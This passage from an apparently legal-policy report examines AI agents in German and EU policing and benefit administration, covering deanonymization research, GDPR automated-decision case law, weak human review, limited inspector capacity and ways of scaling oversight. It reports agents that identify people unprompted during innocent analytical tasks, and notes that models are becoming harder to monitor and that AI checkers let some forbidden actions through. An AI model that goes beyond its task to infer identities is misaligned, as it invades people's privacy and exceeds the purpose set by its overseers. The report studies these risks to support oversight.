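Agents can also identify a person by combining details that identify nobody on their own. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what was left. The agent searched the web and identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile.

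People who link their accounts openly are easier to identify than people who try to hide, so the success rate would be lower for most anonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues also point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. But an investigator might need hours for each person, while an authority could now run the search on 10,000 people for $40,000, at $4 each. The German judges worried in 2023 about losing practical limits like the time investigators need.

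Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to, which matters even more for purpose limitation. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised source and a second source with overlapping details. When the task was an innocent analytical one, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A privacy instruction suppressed this behaviour but made the agents worse at their task. An official who sincerely states a lawful purpose could therefore still receive a name that the purpose did not require.

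Deleting names offers less protection than it used to. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a language model could infer sensitive demographic facts from writing style alone, after the researchers had removed all names and explicit disclosures from the chat logs.

This weakens the census judgment's exception for statistics, which depends on the state giving up the ability to trace data back to individuals. If an agent can restore many of the names for a few dollars each, the state keeps that ability even after deleting them. A city that shares "anonymised" benefit claims with researchers would also have to control which software the researchers use on the claims and whether it can search the web.

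The legal rules handle inferences better than labels and access rights do. The Federal Constitutional Court treats new knowledge from an analysis as a possible interference in its own right, so a conclusion about someone's health or identity needs a justification even if no file contained it. But noticing that an agent has drawn such a conclusion is difficult. The agent might use the conclusion to choose its next search without putting it in a report, and overseers would then depend on its logs or written reasoning to detect it.

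### Does a frozen model count as self-learning?

The language model inside most agents does not change while people use it. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment supports arguments both for and against classifying such a model as a self-learning system, and the classification affects what a police force may do with it.

The judges contrasted self-learning systems with deterministic ones, whose functions cannot evolve independently. This favours a narrow reading, since a frozen model does not evolve. But they also described deterministic systems as "rigidly programmed", which does not fit a language model because no programmer wrote its criteria.

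The judges' own explanation of the term, "i.e. artificial intelligence or AI", supports the broad reading. They were concerned about software that refines search profiles or creates new ones, then combines them at later stages of the analysis. An agent with a frozen model can do this within a single run. It might notice that two fraudulent claims involved lodgers who paid in cash, treat cash payments as suspicious, and search for more of them, although nobody gave it that criterion.

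The table shows what follows from each reading.

| Situation | If a frozen model is not self-learning | If it is self-learning |
|---|---|---|
| German police without an identifiable danger | They may use it if the statute limits the data, the methods and the degree of automation | The statute must exclude it |
| German police with an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest | They may use it, but intrusive methods need a protective legal framework | They may use it only with special safeguards, which the Court has not described |
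| Screening of air passengers in the EU | It must still apply criteria fixed in advance, which rules out most agents | Excluded |
| French decisions by algorithm alone | The authority must be able to explain each decision in detail | Excluded unless the authority controls and approves every change to the rules |

The two readings differ most in the first row, where a parliament could let the police use a tightly restricted agent for precautionary work under the narrow reading but not under the broad one. In the other rows, an agent that is not self-learning often fails for another reason.

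Even the narrow reading covers some agents with frozen models. Some agents save notes or reusable instructions after a run and consult them in the next, so their criteria change with experience although the model stays the same. Suppliers also replace their models, and a new version may weigh the same facts differently. The EU court's exclusion covers changes made without human intervention or review, so an authority that tests and approves each new version would be in a better position than one that installs updates automatically.

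The broad reading fits the courts' reasons better, because the results of a frozen language model can be as hard to trace as those of one that is still learning. But it would also cover simple, harmless tools, such as a frozen model that only reads handwriting on scanned forms. A parliament can avoid the dispute by describing the behaviour it wants to exclude. For instance, it could prohibit software that chooses or weights its own criteria for suspecting people, whether it learned to do so before or during the current run.

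### Treating an open method as the most severe one

Supporters of the German approach have a good answer to the objection that nobody can describe an agent's method in advance. The Federal Constitutional Court judges a statute by the most intrusive use it permits, so it can require the strictest threshold wherever parliament leaves the method open, without predicting what a particular agent will do. In 2023 the Court stated the same relationship in reverse, saying that the less a legislature demands before a search may begin, the more precisely it must define the methods.

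On this view, the state needs stronger grounds to use a less predictable agent. A police force with weaker grounds has to make the agent more predictable, for example by limiting what it can access and how many steps it can take. Officers could run an open-ended agent if a child has been kidnapped and specific facts point to a suspect, but they would need a restricted one for a series of shoplifting cases.

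Even a strict threshold controls only whether a run may start. While looking for the child, the agent could discover that a neighbour has been evading tax, and the original danger would not justify investigating that. The Court left open whether a statute with such a threshold must also restrict data and methods, so the statute might do nothing to stop the agent from investigating unrelated matters.

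The Court has not applied these thresholds to benefit offices. If the strictest one applied there, its effect would be more drastic than in police work. It would amount to a ban on open-ended agents, since an ordinary housing claim involves no danger to anyone's life or to the security of the state. That would be tolerable because checking a claim requires a short list of documents and registers that parliament can name. An agent confined to them could still compare the rent with the lease and calculate the benefit.

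An agent limited to listed registers would miss some fraud that a freer agent might detect. If parliament considers that loss too great, it can add another register to the list by statute, after debating what the register contains and whom it covers. The list would not remove the passport copy from the lodger's contract, so a housing official would still have to decide what to do about the visa.

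## Do human review and outside oversight work as the courts assume?

When courts approve powerful software, they rely on human reviewers like the housing official who decides what to do about the lodger's visa. In the passenger case, the EU judges relied on staff to examine every match. Courts also count on written reasons, logs, inspectors and the chance to sue afterwards. Reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, but they often let discrimination through and tend to become less careful as the software improves. Inspectors find breaches, but mostly in small samples and long after the event.

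### When a machine's result counts as a decision

EU law is stricter when a decision is fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and statutes that contain safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

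The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons).

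A Verfassungsblog analysis (2023) traces this conclusion to the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection, because people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but a bank that only receives a score can't provide it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

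In February 2025 the Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it.

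If officials in a housing office almost always follow an AI agent's recommendations to refuse benefit, each recommendation probably counts as the decision under the GDPR, even if an official signs the letter. A separate EU directive covers police work against crime and has a similar rule. It allows solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone only if a statute authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

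How often officials agree with an agent is a poor measure of whether they are reviewing its recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and officials correct six. They have agreed with it 99.4% of the time, but even perfect reviewers would have agreed 97% of the time. The share of errors they caught, six out of 30, matters more. A city can measure this share by slipping cases with known errors into the officials' work, much as airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage.

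### What happens when people check algorithms

Human review changed little in Poland's job centres. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group. The clerks may sometimes have agreed with the software for good reasons, but they also mentioned lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors.

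Officials don't always defer to algorithms, however. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. They told some participants that a prediction of a teacher's performance came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 people and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

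In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal made them more alert to discrimination, and if so, that alertness may fade.

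The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. For a time, the software displayed some scores incorrectly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

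Police officers in London had less information when they reviewed matches from live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials by the Metropolitan Police and could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, which spared some people an unjustified stop. They lost four other people in the crowd and stopped the remaining 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

#### Discrimination

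Reviewers seem particularly bad at noticing discrimination, perhaps because it is visible only across many cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

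*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for hiring advice attributed to language models. In the study, 528 people chose between job applicants. Without advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred applicants up to 90% of the time.

These results are a serious problem for the passenger ruling, which requires staff to stop discriminatory matches. A reviewer who sees one booking at a time can't tell whether the software flags one ethnic group twice as often as another. Somebody has to compare the results for whole groups. The English judges in *Bridges* wanted this kind of check when they faulted the police for not testing their software for bias.

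#### Better software and less careful reviewers

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

If reviewers of an agent behaved the same way, a poor agent that gets half of 1,000 claims wrong would leave 35 errors after review, and a good one that gets ten wrong would leave three. Claimants would be far better off with the good agent, but each of its errors would have a 30% chance of getting past the reviewer, compared with 7% for the poor agent's. A court that approves a more powerful agent because a person checks the results would be relying on a safeguard that has weakened.

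The same thing can happen with skilled professionals. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job applications. Those with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

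Training doesn't solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice on every case and scored 84.9%. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. The study is small, but these reviewers were experts and had time to think, while few officials processing benefit claims can expect that much time.

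Authorities can make human review more reliable by changing what the reviewer sees and when. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), wrong advice misled people judging criminal defendants more if they saw it before forming their own opinion. A housing official could therefore read the lease and reach a provisional view before opening the agent's recommendation. That takes longer. An official who reads only the agent's summary lacks the kind of independent information that staff in Allegheny County had. The agent's reasoning may not make up for this, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

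### What inspectors have found

Hesse's current police law contains most of the safeguards the German judges asked for. The system must log every access to the analysis platform, hessenDATA, and officers must give reasons for each analysis. According to the statute, the reasons are meant to make officers reflect and to allow later checks. The police force's own data protection officer may inspect random samples.

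The outside inspector is the state's data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel. His annual report, HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), records that a check of hessenDATA began in 2025, when the police had been using the platform for about eight years. The check covered only certain aspects of the platform, but it was too complex and broad for the office to finish within the year. The report therefore contains no figures on how many analyses the inspectors examined or how many broke the rules.

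The law obliges the commissioner to inspect covert measures, such as the use of informants, at least every two years. The report describes the hessenDATA check as an addition to these compulsory inspections. HBDI's *52. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2024) does not list hessenDATA among the office's police inspections for 2023. A parliament could close this gap with one sentence requiring the commissioner to inspect data analysis at least every two years as well.

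The completed inspections were mostly reassuring about whether the authorities had permission to act, and less so about what they did afterwards.

| Inspection in Hesse | Authorisation | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Police wiretaps (finished 2023) | No faults in the orders | Shortcomings in notifying people and in logging |
| Prosecutors' wiretaps (2025) | A judge's order in all 12 files | No clear record of whether people were notified, or why notification was delayed |
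| Undercover officers and informants (finished 2025) | No breaches | None found |
| Police alerts in a European search database (2025) | Three alerts on suspects' contacts, which the commissioner considers unlawful | Two had expired; the police deleted the third |

The notification failures matter because most people can't challenge a secret measure until somebody tells them about it. After an inspection in 2023, the chief public prosecutor's office revised the form for covert measures, but two years later HBDI found that prosecutors still were not using it properly. The commissioner had also objected to four such alerts in 2023, and the police had deleted them while disputing that they were unlawful.

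Inspectors have sometimes uncovered much more. In 2016 the news site netzpolitik.org published a confidential assessment by Andrea Voßhoff, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, of the foreign intelligence service's station in Bad Aibling. Voßhoff found 18 serious violations, including databases the service had set up without the required orders. She also wrote that the service had repeatedly and unlawfully restricted her inspection.

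Other findings concern the legal basis rather than individual searches. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the police had been analysing real data with Palantir's software since October 2020. The state's commissioner pointed out that this needed a legal basis (LDI NRW, 2022), and parliament passed one in 2022. An inspector could find this problem without reading any case files.

But inspectors need a rule to check against. In the preface to LDI NRW's *31. Bericht*, the same commissioner, Bettina Gayk, criticises the state's newer laws for giving the police and the domestic intelligence service a blanket power to use AI. Gayk argues that software for helping officials write clearer letters hardly needs a special power, while software that searches the internet for extremists needs a precise one. An inspector would have difficulty showing that an AI agent doing either had exceeded a power this broad.

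In Bavaria, much of the concern is about uses that the law allows. According to heise online's *Palantir*, the police also use their analysis platform for property crime, which could include organised bicycle theft. The state's commissioner, Thomas Petri, warned that routine use would put large numbers of innocent people at risk of police action. The interior ministry replied that the law covers such crimes and that only specially trained investigators use the software. Petri can criticise these uses, but an inspection would not find a breach.

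### Too few inspectors

Complaints to Hesse's commissioner rose by 58% in 2025, from 3,839 to 6,070, while staff numbers have stayed the same in recent years. Complaints about credit agencies more than tripled, to 1,613. The same office supervises SCHUFA and hessenDATA, so a surge in one field leaves less time for the other. HBDI expects to have to prioritise cases and take longer over them. In North Rhine-Westphalia, complaints rose by 67% to 12,592, and Gayk considers them barely manageable with existing resources.

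Hesse's police reported about 14,000 cases a year on the platform in 2022. If an inspector needed half a day to reconstruct each one, checking them all would take 7,000 working days, or about 35 full-time inspectors. Nobody proposes this, and the Federal Constitutional Court expressly allowed random samples. How large a sample needs to be depends on how rare the breaches are. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, inspectors need

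n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

cases, where p is the share of cases with a breach.

| Share of cases with a breach | Cases to check | Inspector's time at half a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7½ years |

The formula does not include the total number of cases, so a sample of 299 is about as informative for a million runs as for 14,000. Sampling can therefore keep up with AI agents in a way that full review can't. But it can easily miss rare violations, as the last row shows. If one run in a thousand seriously violates someone's rights, a million runs contain 1,000 such violations, and a sample of 299 will probably miss them all.

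All 12 of the prosecutors' files in Hesse contained a judge's order, but a sample that small establishes little. Even if the files had been picked at random from all the state's wiretaps, the result would not be very surprising if as many as 22% of those wiretaps had lacked an order.

Inspectors can use their time better by choosing some cases deliberately. They could use logs to find runs that opened unusually many files, crossed from one authority's data to another's, or ended in a police measure against someone with no previous record. They would still need a random sample, because otherwise they would find only the kinds of breach they already suspected.

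### Friction as a safeguard

Administrative work used to limit the state, though nobody designed it to. An officer who wanted a file from another department had to write to a colleague, who could ask what it was for, say no, or take a week. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that proprietary analysis software can remove this bureaucratic friction, which serves as a control in a state under the rule of law. They add that authorities quickly come to depend on such software, and that a European supplier would pose the same problem as an American one. Mühlhoff (2026) warns in a short English summary, *A New Operating System of the State*, that purpose limitation and the separation of powers could gradually erode as private platforms shape what officials see.

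This goes further than the German judges' concern about losing the practical limit on how much a detective can read. An AI agent with access to both departments' data never has to convince a colleague with a separate duty that there is a good reason to share a file, so the check by a second person is lost too. No safeguard in the statute fails, so an inspector would find nothing wrong.

Friction is a crude safeguard, though, because it slows justified requests as much as improper ones. Warnings about the Magdeburg attacker were spread across authorities, which is hard to defend as a protection of civil liberties. Legislators can instead remove accidental obstacles and add deliberate ones where they are most useful.

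The United States offers some evidence that this works. FBI staff can search for Americans in communications that intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad. In 2021 the FBI stopped including this data in searches by default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. It also began requiring written reasons. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI made about 2.96 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, 119,383 in the following year and 57,094 in the year after that. One hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the first figure, but even without it, searches fell by about 90% the following year.

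The figures don't measure how many useful searches the FBI lost. But much of the earlier searching was evidently done for convenience, and some of it was improper. In one batch, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient link to foreign influence. They could establish this because the system had kept a record, but by then the analyst had already run the searches.

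A requirement to give written reasons would do little to slow an AI agent, which can produce a plausible paragraph for each of 10,000 searches in minutes. If the requirement is meant to make someone hesitate, a person has to write the reasons without a draft from the system.

### Ministers who cannot explain their software

Parliament is another outside overseer. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, points out that the debate about Palantir has concentrated on fundamental rights and neglected the constitution's rules on how state organs relate to one another. The government must answer to parliament for what its authorities do, and it can do so only if it understands how the products it uses work. Nicklas fears that political responsibility will otherwise become meaningless.

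Suppose a member of parliament asks why the police searched the home of a man who turned out to be innocent. If a detective made the mistake, the minister can find out what the detective believed and change the instructions. If the software ranked the man first and only the supplier can find out why, the minister can apologise but can't promise it won't happen again. Courts can't solve this problem, because they rule on whether a search was legal, not on whether buying the software was wise.

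Ministers have never personally understood every tool their officials use. Few could explain a DNA test, but they rely on scientists in public laboratories who can. The argument from Nicklas is therefore most convincing as a demand that the state employ people who understand the system independently of its supplier and have the right to examine it. With a language model, even the supplier's engineers may be unable to explain a particular result. The ministry could still report how often the agent makes mistakes, which data it opens and who approved its use.

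### Which safeguards can keep up with agents

If an agent took 100 steps in each of Hesse's 14,000 cases, it would take 1.4 million steps a year. Spending one minute reviewing each step would take more than 23,000 hours, the working time of about 15 people. If the agents took ten times as many steps, the police would need about 150 people to review them.

| Safeguard | Effort as agents do more | Main weakness |
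|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Almost none for people | A log records what the agent opened, but not whether it had good grounds |
| Automatic checks against exact rules | Almost none for people | They work for a list of permitted databases, but not for a standard such as an identifiable danger |
| Random samples | Roughly constant | They find breaches late and miss rare ones |
| Planted errors | Roughly constant | They test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of |
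| Written reasons from an officer | Grows with the number of runs | Officers may copy the same phrases |
| A person who checks every result | Grows with the number of results | Reviewers pay less attention to each one |
| Prior approval by a judge | Grows with the number of requests | Busy judges may approve almost everything |
| Later access to a court | Grows with the number of complaints | People have to find out first |

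Authorities could use a second AI model to apply the vaguer standards to every step an agent takes. Such checkers would keep up with any number of agents, but those that Yang and colleagues tested let through some forbidden actions even when they had complete rules. The checkers could help inspectors decide which runs to look at first, but they would be a poor replacement for the person who, according to the EU judges, must examine a match without automated means.

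The safeguards that can't keep up are also the ones that involve someone's judgement about an individual. An authority can keep them by using them only for the few steps that matter most to the person affected, such as a refusal of benefit, a transfer to another authority or a search of a home. It can also limit how much the agents do to what its staff can review. If a careful review of a proposed refusal takes 15 minutes, an official can do about 30 a day. A city with five reviewers would then limit its agents to 150 proposed refusals a day and hold the rest until someone can review them.
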